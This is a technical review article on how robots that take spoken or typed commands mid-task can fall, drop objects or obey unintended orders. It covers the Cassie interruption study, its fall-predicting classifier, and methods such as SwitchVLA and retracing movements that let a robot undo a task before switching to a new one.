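# Harmful command interruptions in deployed robots: operator corrections, misheard speech and hostile agents

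## How a robot takes commands and how a new command can do harm

A command interruption is a new command that reaches a robot while it is carrying out an earlier one. Because the robot is already moving, a badly timed command can make it fall, drop what it holds, start a job nobody wanted, or stop when stopping does damage. The problem is fairly new. Industrial robots mostly work in guarded cells, and until recently even robots that took commands in ordinary language tended to finish each one and wait for the next. Companies are now trying out robots in warehouses and hospitals, and researchers are building robots that take spoken commands while they work.

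### From the microphone to the motors

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, describe their wheeled humanoid robot in enough detail to trace one order, "put the vacuum back", through every level of its control system.

The microphone picks up any sound in the room, and software cuts that sound into utterances, usually with a test for whether anyone is speaking. The test can be a crude loudness threshold. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that takes spoken Korean commands and treats any sound below −40 decibels as noise, so a loud television could pass the test.

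Speech recognition, software that turns sound into text, then produces a transcript. Often the later stages get only this transcript, which leaves out the voice and any sign of whom the speaker was talking to. Some newer designs skip the transcript. Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, map raw speech straight to motor commands, because a separate speech recognition stage adds delay and passes its errors on. This leaves no text to check before the robot moves.

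Pixel's transcript goes to a planner, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model that handles images as well as text. The planner also gets a picture from the robot's head camera, and it picks steps from a fixed library of skills. The user has to confirm the plan before the robot moves. Each skill comes with one fixed sentence for the stage below, so that stage receives "put the vacuum back" or something equally short, however the user phrased the request. Pudasaini, Bethala and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive Social Interaction with VR and LLM-Assisted Humanoids*, use the language model GPT-4 to turn speech into a smaller set of commands for a walking robot, such as move, rotate, stop and stand. GPT-4 sometimes misinterpreted what people said, so they had the system ask for confirmation whenever the model was uncertain, though this doesn't catch mistakes the model makes with confidence.

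Below the planner sits the policy, the learned program that maps what the robot senses, and usually a command, to its next actions. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write it as a probability distribution:

$$\pi(a_t \mid v_{\le t}, s_{\le t}, l)$$

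Here $a_t$ is the next action, $v$ the camera images so far, $l$ the instruction, and $s$ the readings from the robot's own joints, which some systems leave out. From here on, "robot state" means the positions and speeds of the robot's body at a given moment, together with what it is holding or touching. An interruption replaces $l$ in the middle of a task, and the same policy can then output quite different movements for the same scene.

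Many policies plan in action chunks, short runs of movements that the policy plans at once and carries out before it uses new camera images. Li and colleagues call this interval a visual "blind spot". Pixel plans its next chunk while the current one is still running, and treats the movements that will finish before the new chunk is ready as fixed. A new instruction therefore takes effect slightly late, starting from wherever those movements leave the arms.

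Last come the controllers. Pixel's whole-body controller turns targets for the hands and head into joint movements 200 times a second. Under it, motor controllers for the arms, torso and head set the torque, or turning force, at each joint. Leaving out the terms for gravity and other corrections, the rule is

$$\tau = k_p(q^{\star} - q) + k_d(\dot{q}^{\star} - \dot{q})$$

where $q$ is the joint's position, $\dot{q}$ its speed, the starred values are the targets, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ set how stiffly the joint responds. The further a target jumps from where the joint is, the harder the motor pushes. An abrupt change of command can reach the body as a jolt unless some stage above smooths it, and Pixel's whole-body controller does cap acceleration for this sort of reason. Nothing at this level records who asked for the change.

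Commands can also reach a robot as typed text, remote-control signals or messages from other machines, and a safeguard inside speech recognition covers none of these. A typed command enters where the speech transcript would, so it skips the microphone and any filter there. Remote-control signals enter much later in the path. Pixel's operators (the people entitled to give it commands) can steer it with handheld virtual-reality controllers over the robot's own Wi-Fi network, and those signals go directly to the whole-body controller, bypassing both the planner and the policy. Messages from other machines can enter at several points, because the stages are often separate programs that send each other messages. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), for instance, a speech program passes its text to a planning program through ROS 2, widely used robot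 software. Unless that channel checks its senders, another program with access to it could send the planner a command that nobody spoke.

### Taking turns and listening all the time

The simplest way to run this path is to handle one order at a time. *SocialCoAct* (2026) describes a humanoid that works in turns: it records an utterance, transcribes it, plans the whole response, checks each action against a list of permitted ones, and only then moves. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe in *VITA-E* that leading VLAs typically rely on a similar assumption, that the instruction is given once at the start and doesn't change.

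They object that such a robot cannot be interrupted during a task. If someone calls out that the baby is asleep and the bedroom should wait, the robot keeps cleaning. Their robot runs two copies of the model at once, one acting and one listening, and the listening copy can take over. Pixel's users can also pause, stop or revise the plan by voice at any time. *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025) describes a single model that accepts remarks such as "Pause here" in the middle of a movement.

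Letting a robot take commands at any time seems clearly worthwhile, but it changes what the designer has to worry about. A robot that works in turns usually receives each command at rest, so testers can cover most cases by trying the commands from a few resting postures. A robot that listens all the time can receive any command in any state, including in mid-stride or while carrying a full glass to the table, and nobody can test every combination. It also hears far more speech that has nothing to do with it. When a new command interrupts a task, the unfinished work may leave a hazard, such as an open drawer at shin height.

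*Premover* (2026) describes a robot that starts to move as soon as it has received enough of a sentence to act on, while the person is still speaking. A single sentence can then be both a command and an interruption, for example if it ends in "actually, leave it".

### Why a two-legged robot cannot simply freeze

How much harm a badly timed interruption does depends on the robot's body. An arm on a fixed base can usually freeze safely, though freezing can hurt someone if the gripper has just closed on their finger. According to the trade article *Beyond the Collision* in Machine Design, cutting power typically makes a stationary arm safe but makes a walking humanoid fall, which may do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. Pixel is somewhere in between. It stands on wheels, and the screw that raises its upper body holds its position without power.

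ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Prather and Keller write in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) that most existing standards assume machines that are fixed or stay upright without active control. They put the average current humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg, heavy enough that it could badly hurt a toddler if it fell on one. Rainbow Robotics' manual page *emergency stop procedures*, for a legged robot, reserves the emergency button for real emergencies because it cuts power to all the motors, and warns that the legs do not lock afterwards.

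Cassie, a human-sized two-legged robot, is at the far end of this range. *Interruptive Language Control of Bipedal Locomotion* (Malik, Lee and Fern, 2024) describes a controller for Cassie that accepts new text commands, worded like speech, at any time. Its walking policy sets new joint targets 50 times a second, and the motor controllers track them at 2,000 times a second. The command "stop" makes the robot step in place. People normally drive this policy with a handheld remote control, and doing so safely takes considerable experience. The language system sends the policy the same kind of speed and turning commands, so a beginner can now ask for a sharp change without knowing, as a practised driver would, when the robot can handle one.

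### Three sources of interruptions, and two questions to ask of each

Malik and colleagues named three sources of harmful interruptions. Operators give new commands, or amend or correct earlier ones. Background noise and speech recognition errors together produce commands that nobody gave. Hostile agents, meaning here people, programs or other robots that aim to cause harm or disruption, issue commands chosen to suit the robot's current state. The next section describes the researchers' experiment on how such commands affect Cassie's balance.

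Knowing the source of a command is useful in a later investigation. When a command arrives, the robot must use the command and its own sensors to determine whether someone with authority meant it and, separately, whether the robot can carry it out safely now.

| Command | Did someone with authority mean it? | Can the robot do it safely now? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator says "turn left" to a robot at full run | Yes | No |
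| A television character says "go to the kitchen" while the robot stands folding laundry | No | Yes |
| A stranger orders a sudden reversal just as the robot is off balance | No | No |
| An operator says "the blue cup, not the red one" while the arm is still reaching | Yes | Yes |

The first operator's order can do harm because of its timing, and the same order may be harmless a second later. Checking the operator's voice, badge or password would not help, because the operator would pass the check and the robot might still fall. One remedy is for the robot to wait for a safe point, a moment when it can stop what it is doing without dropping something, spilling something or falling.

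When the command comes from the television, by contrast, the robot is steady, the way is clear, and a check of the robot's state finds nothing wrong. So the robot puts down the laundry and walks to the kitchen. Nobody gets hurt in this case, but if the robot had been tending a pan on the stove instead of carrying laundry, the unfinished task could matter more than the new one.

The stranger's order fails on both counts, so either check would block it if the check worked. I still think it is the hardest of the four to stop, because the stranger is deliberately trying to get past the checks. A stranger could get past the first by imitating the operator's voice, and past the second by finding a moment that it misjudges.

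The correction about the cup has to pass both checks quickly, because once the gripper has closed on the red cup, following the same correction requires a different action.

A command has authority only if the speaker is entitled to give it and means it for the robot. An operator who tells a colleague on the phone to "just drop it" is entitled to command the robot but isn't addressing it. If noise masks the first word when an operator says "don't turn left", the robot receives the opposite of the intended order. A check that recognises the operator's voice would accept both commands.

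The two questions also need information from opposite ends of the command path. The speaker's voice is available at the microphone but is usually lost once the speech is transcribed. Joint positions and speeds are available at the motors, but the upper stages may never receive them. For example, Pixel's planner works from camera images, and its policy gets no joint readings either. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors in perception carry through into reasoning, plans and actions. A misheard order is a clear example, since it reaches the planner as well-formed text. To answer both questions, a robot has to pass some information along the path or check at both ends.

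### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Any such check can produce a false accept, where the robot acts on a command it should have refused, or a false reject, where it refuses a command it should have obeyed.

The Korean-speaking arm acts on an utterance only if the confidence score is above 0.9 and the text is within two edits (a letter added, removed or changed) of a command it knows. Lowering the 0.9 threshold lets more noise through as commands, but raising it makes the arm reject more real orders. These can include orders to stop, because the design applies the same threshold to the words for "stop" and "start".

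Small error rates add up when a robot listens all day. Suppose a household robot hears 1,000 sentences a day, and 20 of them are commands for it. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the other 980, it acts on about ten commands a day that nobody gave it, half as many as the real ones. A stricter setting might reduce that to one a day but make the robot miss two or three of the 20 real commands.

Whether that is a good trade depends on which commands the robot wrongly refuses. A robot that refuses a new command often carries on with the old one, so a refusal can prolong what the operator was trying to stop. If she says "turn left" because a child has run into the robot's path, a false reject keeps the robot moving toward the child. People who are ignored may also start to shout, grab the robot, or switch the check off.

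Designers can make some commands easier to trigger than others. The arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* passes an order to its planner only if the utterance ends in the word "execute", whereas "STOP" triggers the emergency stop without any closing word and holds until the user says "OKAY". This is sensible for an arm that can freeze, because a false "stop" wastes some time, while missing a real one could result in someone losing a hand. A two-legged robot in mid-stride can't simply freeze, so its fallback, meaning what it does when it refuses or delays a command, has to be a movement that keeps it upright.

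## A walking robot that falls when commands change: the Cassie study

Malik and colleagues interrupted their Cassie controller with new commands tens of thousands of times in simulation. The robot usually fell in fewer than 1% of episodes. They then added a classifier that holds back badly timed commands, which prevented roughly three quarters of the falls. However, a robot that works all day could still fall often at a 1% failure rate, and it is unclear how much of the classifier's benefit would carry over to a real robot.

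### How Cassie follows a sentence

The controller starts with a language model, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, which turns the command into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers used this model off the shelf and did not change it during their own training.

The part they trained is a small transformer, a neural network that works on sequences. Every 20 milliseconds, it takes in the embedding and up to six seconds of robot states since the command arrived, and outputs a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. The history helps with commands like "walk backward for 5 steps", where the network has to track the robot's progress. The network also signals when the command is complete, after which all three speeds drop to zero and Cassie steps in place.

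The walking policy turns these speeds into movement. It was trained in simulation in earlier work, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), and the researchers froze it too. It calculates a target for each of the ten leg joints from the target speeds, the positions and speeds of Cassie's joints and the motion of its pelvis, without using a camera.

When a new command arrives, the transformer discards its history, so the target speeds can jump. Cassie walks forward or backward at 0.8 metres a second, sidesteps at 0.25, turns at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) a second and runs forward at 2 metres a second. If an order to run arrives while the robot is walking backward, the target can change by 2.8 metres a second from one 20-millisecond time step to the next. The paper describes no stage that smooths such changes, so the walking policy has to handle them.

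Those movements and stepping in place make up the eight basic commands. An operator can limit a command to between 1 and 6 seconds or footsteps, and join commands with "then" or "while".

The researchers wrote the commands themselves instead of recording people giving orders. They wrote four phrasings for each basic command, combined them with templates, and had a program calculate the target speeds for each sentence. Each simulated demonstration began after two seconds of random speed commands, so the transformer learned to take control of a robot that was already moving.

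The system followed wordings from this set almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped to 86.68% on 100 new wordings of the basic commands written by a language model, averaged over eight random starts per command and five trained copies of the system. An operator who phrases an order unusually can therefore trigger an unintended movement even without background noise. The fall tests mostly leave this problem out because their random interruptions all use wordings from the training set.

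### Interrupting it on purpose

Each test episode began with a random command, which Cassie carried out undisturbed for two seconds. It then received one to four new commands, at one of five rates from 0.4 to 2.0 a second. The episode counted as a success if Cassie was still upright three seconds after the last command. Malik and colleagues ran 2,048 episodes for every combination of command count and rate, and repeated the set with a different kind of interruption, for a total of nearly 82,000 episodes before they added any defence.

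In one set, the new commands were random picks from the training data. In the other, which the paper calls adversarial, each new command was equally likely to be random or chosen to conflict as much as possible with the current one. If Cassie was walking backward and turning right, for instance, the conflicting command might be to run forward and turn left.

The failure rate was usually under 1%. Adversarial interruptions generally caused more falls than random ones, and the rate rose with the number of interruptions. The researchers take this rise to mean that the disturbances compound, presumably because each new command reaches a robot that hasn't yet recovered from the last. That seems plausible, but some increase would appear anyway. If every interruption had the same independent chance $p$ of causing a fall, four of them would cause at least one with probability

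$$1-(1-p)^4 \approx 4p$$

when $p$ is small. The disturbances compound only if the risk grows faster than this, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

Failures became slightly rarer as the commands came faster. The researchers' explanation is that at high rates a new command can arrive before the robot has responded much to the previous one. If someone says "run" and then "stop" half a second later, Cassie has barely started to run. At 0.4 commands a second, it has two and a half seconds to get up to speed, so it has more momentum when the next command arrives. The trend is weak, however, and the counts are small. A 1% failure rate over 2,048 episodes is about 20 falls, and chance alone would typically move that number by four or five either way.

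The test also has no condition without interruptions, so it doesn't show how often Cassie would have fallen anyway. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid that was only following speed commands fell 21 times in 1,024 thirty-second runs, or 2.1%. Still, the interruptions probably caused most of Cassie's falls, because holding back some of the commands prevented most of the falls.

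### Waiting for a safer moment

The idea of waiting for a safe point is older than the Cassie study. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023), a thesis, argues that a robot should switch to a new behaviour only inside that behaviour's region of attraction, the set of states from which the behaviour can bring the robot under control. *Gait Switching and Enhanced Stabilization of Walking Robots with Deep Learning-based Reachability* (2024) estimates such regions for a simple two-link walker. A robot in state $x$ may switch to gait $\beta$ only if $x \in \Omega(\beta)$, where $\Omega(\beta)$ is the region for that gait.

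Malik and colleagues instead trained a classifier on examples of falls. From the robot's current state and the embedding of the new command, it estimates the probability that the command will lead to a fall. The researchers collected training examples by running more interruption episodes in simulation. If Cassie fell, they labelled every robot state from the arrival of the last command before the fall to the end of the episode "unstable". Episodes without a fall supplied the "stable" examples. Since these were far more common, the researchers discarded enough of them to balance the two groups.

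They trained one classifier on random interruptions and another on adversarial ones, and scored both by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen unstable example a higher risk than a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The classifier trained on adversarial interruptions scored 0.995 on adversarial test examples and 0.996 on random ones. The classifier trained on random interruptions scored 0.966 on adversarial examples and 0.971 on random ones. Oddly, training on adversarial interruptions worked better even for random ones. Perhaps the adversarial episodes contain a wider range of falls, but the researchers leave the question open.

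The researchers put the classifier trained on adversarial data into the controller. If the classifier predicts that a new command is safe, Cassie follows it at once. Otherwise Cassie keeps following its old command, and the classifier runs again every 20 milliseconds on the latest robot state until it predicts that the new one is safe. If another command arrives first, the waiting command counts as ignored.

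The researchers set the probability threshold to catch over 99% of unstable examples, which meant wrongly flagging just under 3% of stable ones. They preferred some late or lost commands to more falls.

| | Random interruptions | Adversarial interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut in failures | 73.5% | 80.1% |
| Commands ignored | under 1% | under 3% |
| Average delay | 0.066 steps (1.3 milliseconds) | 0.41 steps (8.2 milliseconds) |

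With the classifier running, the failure rate was usually under 0.2%. The average delays were small, but most commands probably don't wait at all, so those that do wait longer than average. If one adversarial command in 50 had to wait, an average of 0.41 steps would mean that each delayed command waited about 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. Cassie covers 80 centimetres in that time at its running speed.

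### Rare failures over many episodes

Suppose every episode has the same chance $p$ of ending in a fall, and no episode affects another. The chance of at least one fall in $N$ episodes is then $1-(1-p)^N$. For 200 episodes at 1% and at 0.2%, this gives

$$1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87 \qquad\qquad 1-0.998^{200} \approx 0.33$$

Over 200 episodes, the robot has about an 87% chance of falling at least once without the classifier, and about 33% with it. The episodes are short, so 200 of them take less than an hour. A robot at work would get new commands less often than in the test, so the same number of interruptions might take days. But over a long enough period, the classifier mainly postpones the first fall. With a 0.2% chance of falling in each episode, the chance of at least one fall reaches 87% after 1,000 episodes instead of 200.

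Real episodes would not be fully independent. An operator who habitually calls "run" just as the robot backs away from a shelf will repeat the same dangerous combination, so the average rate from a simulation with random commands won't describe that household very well.

The classifier can also delay many stable commands. Suppose 10,000 commands interrupt the robot and 100 of them (1%) are unstable. If the classifier catches 99% of the unstable commands, it holds 99 and lets one through. If it also holds 3% of the 9,900 stable commands, that is 297 needless delays, and three out of four held commands would be stable. This assumes that the error rates on the researchers' test examples also apply to commands in use. The reported false alarm rate is under 3%, so 297 is an upper limit.

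Most of the 297 held commands would probably wait only briefly, since the simulated robot ignored so few commands altogether. A short delay seems worth it to prevent most of the falls, unless the held command is "stop", which the classifier does not exempt.

### Why the classifier may be worse than its score

The classifier catches over 99% of unstable examples, yet it prevented only 73.5% to 80.1% of the falls.

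The labels may explain part of the gap. Because every state from the last command to the end of a failed episode counts as unstable, many of the unstable examples show a robot that is already tipping over. These are easy to recognise, but doing so is little use because the robot has already accepted the command. A fall lasting one second would yield 50 unstable examples, only one of which shows the moment the command arrived. A classifier could miss half of these arrival moments and still catch 99% of all unstable examples. The paper gives no separate score for arrival moments.

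Neighbouring examples also come from the same fall, 20 milliseconds apart, so they must look nearly identical. Malik and colleagues used 80% of the examples for training and 20% for testing, but they don't say whether they kept all the examples from each episode in the same set. If they didn't, the training set contained near-copies of many test examples.

Keeping the old command can also fail. A robot may be outside the region of attraction for the new gait while drifting out of the region for the old one, in which case it falls either way. The classifier doesn't take the old command as an input, so it cannot compare the risk of switching with the risk of carrying on. The 2023 thesis on difficult terrain discusses steering the robot towards a state from which the switch will work, instead of waiting for it to reach one.

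Delay can also prolong whatever the operator was trying to stop, and a test that records only falls would count that as a success. Such a test also doesn't measure how an interruption affects a half-finished household job.

The label "adversarial" overstates how hostile the harder set of interruptions is. A fixed rule picks each conflicting command from the current command alone, without measuring which foot is on the ground or how far the body is leaning. The commands arrive on a regular schedule, and about half of them are random. A hostile agent who watched the robot could choose worse moments, so failure rates could be higher than in these tests. The 80.1% cut in failures might also shrink against someone who looked for the classifier's mistakes. Instead of delaying a command, a filter could make it milder.

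The researchers did all the interruption tests in simulation because such rare failures are hard to reproduce reliably on the real robot. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 episodes in a row without a fall, because $0.998^{1500}$ is about 0.05. Breaking the hardware is also expensive. *Feedback Control of a Cassie Bipedal Robot* (2018) describes an overhead gantry for catching the robot if it fell, but the team still damaged a leg that June and sent the robot back for repairs.

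Researchers had already moved walking policies trained this way from simulation to real robots, so the simulated results are a reasonable first estimate. But a small error in how the simulator models a foot slipping or a motor lagging could matter a lot when a robot is close to falling, which is when the classifier has to be right.

### Later tests with other robots

No later study appears to have repeated the Cassie test, and many evaluations still leave out interruptions. In one test in *SuperMimic* (2026), a simulated humanoid follows 672 speed commands for five seconds each, starting from standing every time. The benchmark for four-legged robots in *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025) keeps one command for the whole episode. Tests like these can measure how well a robot holds a speed, but not whether changing from one command to another is dangerous.

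The closest successor to the Cassie study is *ADAPT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compared several controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use, as text commands changed. Its own controller succeeded in 98.4% of cases. Its reproduction of *LangWBC* (2025), which also maps language directly to whole-body movement, succeeded in 92.3%, and an offline version of TextOp, which plans a motion and then has a separate controller track it, succeeded in 52.2%. The robots, commands and episodes all differ from those in the Cassie study, so the failure rates of 1.6% for *ADAPT* and under 1% for Cassie don't show which controller is safer.

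Wu and colleagues trained the robot to stay up when the command changes, rather than delaying the new command. They added a small policy that corrects the movements of the lower body, and switched the command at random every 5 to 10 seconds while training it. The robot stayed up more often with this correction than without it, when the success rate was 80.4%. But the correction also made its movements harder to recognise as the ones commanded. On successful runs, the share of motions that best matched the right command fell from 59.5% to 44.6%.

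*SafeFlow* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also refuses commands, but its gate checks the text and the planned motion rather than the robot's measured state, and after a refusal the robot stands instead of carrying on with the old command. In a demonstration on a real G1, the robot was ordered to do a double backflip mid-sequence, stood, and then went on with later commands. One of the gate's checks measures how unstable the motion generator has become. As a predictor of falls, this check had an AUROC of 0.617 with one low-level controller and up to 0.899 with larger ones. These scores are far below the 0.995 for Cassie, but the comparison is rough because the check was not trained on falls and does not measure the robot's body directly.

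*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison. It studied a single command, an emergency stop, issued at the first step to a simulated G1 placed in states from recordings of human motion. The robot came to a safe stand in 96.4% of 179,650 valid episodes, and the predictors of whether a stop would succeed had AUROCs of about 0.97. Since the command arrives at the start of each episode, this looks closer to the decision a robot has to make in use, and it makes the Cassie result more believable. A robot's state does seem to contain most of the information needed to foresee a fall.

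The emergency-stop study also found that failure rates varied widely between motions. In another test, Long and colleagues ran ten trials on each of 59 recorded motions, triggering the stop near the motion's riskiest moment. Motions with a peak danger score of 0.6 or less led to failure in 9 of 510 trials, while those above 1.0 led to failure in all 30. An average failure rate of 1% for Cassie could likewise combine many harmless moments with a few in which a particular command nearly always makes it fall.

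Both kinds of predictor need examples of falls to learn from. Long and colleagues point out that most fall predictors depend on the controller that produced their training data, and *SafeFall* (2025) had to retrain its predictor for a different walking controller. The Cassie classifier probably has this weakness too, so every update to the walking policy might require new simulated falls. Long and colleagues reduce the problem by learning what happens under one fixed stopping policy, whatever the robot was doing before. This is harder for a robot that has to accept any command.

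Hand-written rules avoid the need for training data. *WAVE-Go* (2026) describes a robot with wheels on its legs that changes posture or mode only if it passes every one of a series of yes-or-no checks. Before it crouches, for example, it must be stationary and stable, with enough clearance from obstacles. *Anticipatory Gait Switching for Quadrupeds via Look-Ahead MDP Planning* (2026) notes that a real four-legged robot may have to stop and wait before a climbing gait engages reliably. Engineers can inspect such rules and test them one by one. But a rule that makes the robot stop first would prevent Cassie from going straight from a walk into a run, and for a two-legged robot, stopping is itself a change that can go wrong.

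The evidence from real humanoids is so far mostly demonstrations. *FORGE* (2026) changed a G1's speed commands as it moved, and the robot followed them closely. The commands included reversals of direction and turns of up to 3 radians a second, fifteen times Cassie's turning rate. *HIPC* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) switched a real G1's goals during movement in five set-ups, with three trials each. This shows that real robots can change course while moving, but a robot that fell in 1% of trials would still get through all 15 without a fall about 86% of the time.

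## Correcting a robot that has already started a task

An operator who sees a robot reaching for the wrong cup will say "no, the other cup". Even a legitimate, well-meant correction like this can cause an accident, because the robot has to abandon one job halfway and start another. Suppose a robot is carrying a full glass of water to the table when the operator says "no, bring me the newspaper instead". It should put the glass down somewhere safe before fetching the newspaper. In tests of similar changes, policies have often continued the old job, or started the new one without dealing with what the robot was holding.

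People have been correcting robots by voice for several years, mostly on tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. In *No, to the Right* (2023), a person steered a robot arm with hand controls, and spoken corrections changed how the arm responded to them. *Interactive Language* (2023) trained an arm to push blocks around a table while a person gave it spoken instructions. If that arm pushes a block too far, the person can tell it to move the block back, but a spoken correction can't undo the spill after a robot drops a full glass.

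### When the robot ignores the correction

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether policies act on the object an order names. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and changed each order to name a different object in the same scene. For example, they replaced the alphabet soup in "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" with the butter. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the episodes they examined, the arm still fetched the original object.

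OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that completed 97.1% of the unaltered tasks, did especially badly. Fei and colleagues concluded that the policy was largely ignoring the words in its orders. That would explain why its success had dropped by only 15.6 points when the researchers reworded the orders without changing the task, a result that could be mistaken for a good grasp of language.

A policy can learn to do this if each arrangement of objects in its training data nearly always comes with the same instruction, because it can then work out what to do from the picture alone. The data also give it little practice with language. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

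The LIBERO-Plus test used a changed order from the start of the episode, so it did not cover corrections made mid-task. Those may be harder still to follow, because the robot is already moving toward the old object. *DeRail* (2026) describes an arm that was reaching for a bowl when its order changed to a task at the stove. The earlier movement kept pulling it toward the bowl. Even a policy with extra training on the instruction "remain still" often failed to stop when it received that instruction mid-task.

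Language models that choose a robot's actions can have a milder form of the same problem. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) tested four such models on fixed scenes from a real robot, each with a list of possible actions, and varied the command. All four were better at keeping the right decision when only the wording changed than at updating it when the task changed. Three are small models, so a stronger planner might do better.

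For the robot with the glass, ignoring the correction is usually the milder failure, because the water arrives and the operator has to ask again. But if she changed her mind because she noticed a crack in the glass, the robot is bringing her something that could cut her.

### When the robot obeys from an unfamiliar position

A policy may also process the new order correctly but fail to carry it out. Its training demonstrations for "fetch the newspaper" probably all began with the arm in a standard pose and the gripper empty. They would not show what to do if the robot receives this order while holding a glass of water over the floor, so its next movements are partly guesswork.

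In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the term "task islands" for states from which a policy cannot complete a task that it performs reliably from the usual start. They tested three VLAs on 71 pairs of simulated tasks, changing the instruction at three different times. When they replaced the instruction and did nothing else, the policies completed the new task in only 3% to 26% of cases.

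These success rates combine failures with very different consequences. A robot told to switch from the water to the newspaper scores zero whether it carries on with the water or drops it on the floor. Anyone judging whether a robot is safe to correct would need a separate count of dropped objects.

### Putting the first object back

One remedy is to demonstrate every switch from one task to another, but the number of switches grows quickly. With 20 tasks there are 380 ordered pairs, and in each pair the switch can come at any moment during the first task. *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for these demonstrations by making new training examples out of ordinary ones.

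Their policy receives the old order as well as the new one, along with camera images and a yes-or-no estimate of whether the robot is touching an object. It then predicts an action chunk and one of three modes. If $a_t$ is the recorded action at time $t$ and a chunk has $K$ actions, the training target is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} (a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+K}) & \text{forward: the order matches the demonstration} \\ (a_{t-1}, \dots, a_{t-K}) & \text{rollback: the order has changed, and the robot is touching an object} \\ \text{path to the new task's usual start} & \text{advance: the order has changed, and the robot is touching nothing} \end{cases}$$

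The rollback examples are demonstrations played backward and paired with a command that doesn't match them. In the advance mode, the path is a straight line between joint positions that ends at the average starting pose of the new task's demonstrations.

A robot trained this way should carry the glass back the way it came, lower it onto the counter and let go. Once it is no longer touching the glass, it can move to the usual starting pose for the newspaper and continue as normal.

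Li and colleagues labeled contact in the demonstrations by having GPT-4o look at one wrist-camera image every three seconds and combining its answers with readings of how far the gripper was open. People who checked a sample of these labels found 80.7% correct. The researchers consider this good enough for training because the policy only has to learn the general pattern. But when the robot is holding a full glass, a wrong estimate of contact could make it choose "advance" and swing the glass across the room.

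They tested changes of order before contact, during contact and after the robot had finished the first task's action. The simulated tests covered nine pairs of tasks, and the real ones used two workstations with two-armed robots. Each evaluation had 12 trials. The table gives success rates in percent, with a slash between the results for the two workstations.

| Policy | No change | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
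|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 92.3 | 40.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated | 98.0 | 40.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| SwitchVLA, simulated | 93.0 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 68.7 |
| π0, real | 97.9 / 100.0 | 50.1 / 75.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 32.0 / 64.6 |
| SwitchVLA, real | 95.9 / 100.0 | 99.3 / 95.1 | 95.1 / 96.5 | 75.0 / 94.4 |

π0, a widely used VLA, does about as well as SwitchVLA when the order doesn't change mid-task, so a test without interruptions would not show how differently they handle a changed order. When the order changed during contact, real robots running π0 never succeeded, and the two other comparison policies succeeded at most 4.8% of the time. The robots often failed by dropping objects or ignoring orders.

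The scoring rule accounts for some of this gap. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the first task as the researchers had specified and then completed the second. During contact, the robot had to undo the first task, but the comparison policies had not been trained to put things back. The rule is still right for a full glass, because a robot that drops the glass and then brings the newspaper should not count as successful.

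SwitchVLA did much better on real robots than in simulation when the change came during contact, and it is unclear why. The real tasks had 200 demonstrations each and the simulated ones had 50, which may explain part of the gap, but the tasks were also different. In a longer test on real robots with five changes in a row, the success rate fell to 54.2%.

The contact estimate also contains very little information, since it is the same for a full glass, an empty glass and a drawer handle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that contact is only a stand-in for progress through a task and may not work for tasks whose stages do not depend on touch.

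### Retracing the movements first

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without training the policy to put things back, using a method called "undo before redo". The robot stores the commands it has sent to its arm. When the instruction changes, it replays them in reverse with opposite signs, keeping the gripper open. This returns the arm to roughly where it started before the policy receives the new instruction.

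They tested it in simulation on two policies built on video-generation models, Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy. Each policy executed three action chunks of the wrong task before the correction arrived. The table shows the share of episodes in which each policy completed the corrected request.

| Correction | Fast-WAM, no retracing | Fast-WAM, retracing | Cosmos Policy, no retracing | Cosmos Policy, retracing |
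|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different task | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Different object | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |

When Fast-WAM is switched to a different task, this raises the number of successful episodes from 3 to 41 out of 45. The policy could evidently do the second task, and the robot's position was the main obstacle.

The results for a different object are harder to interpret. In a separate test, Fast-WAM was told to deliver the wrong object and received no correction, but it delivered the right one in 0.53 of episodes. The right object was the one used in the scene's standard task, so the policy presumably relied on the image, as in the LIBERO-Plus test. Some of the successes counted in the 0.71 rate probably did not depend on the correction either.

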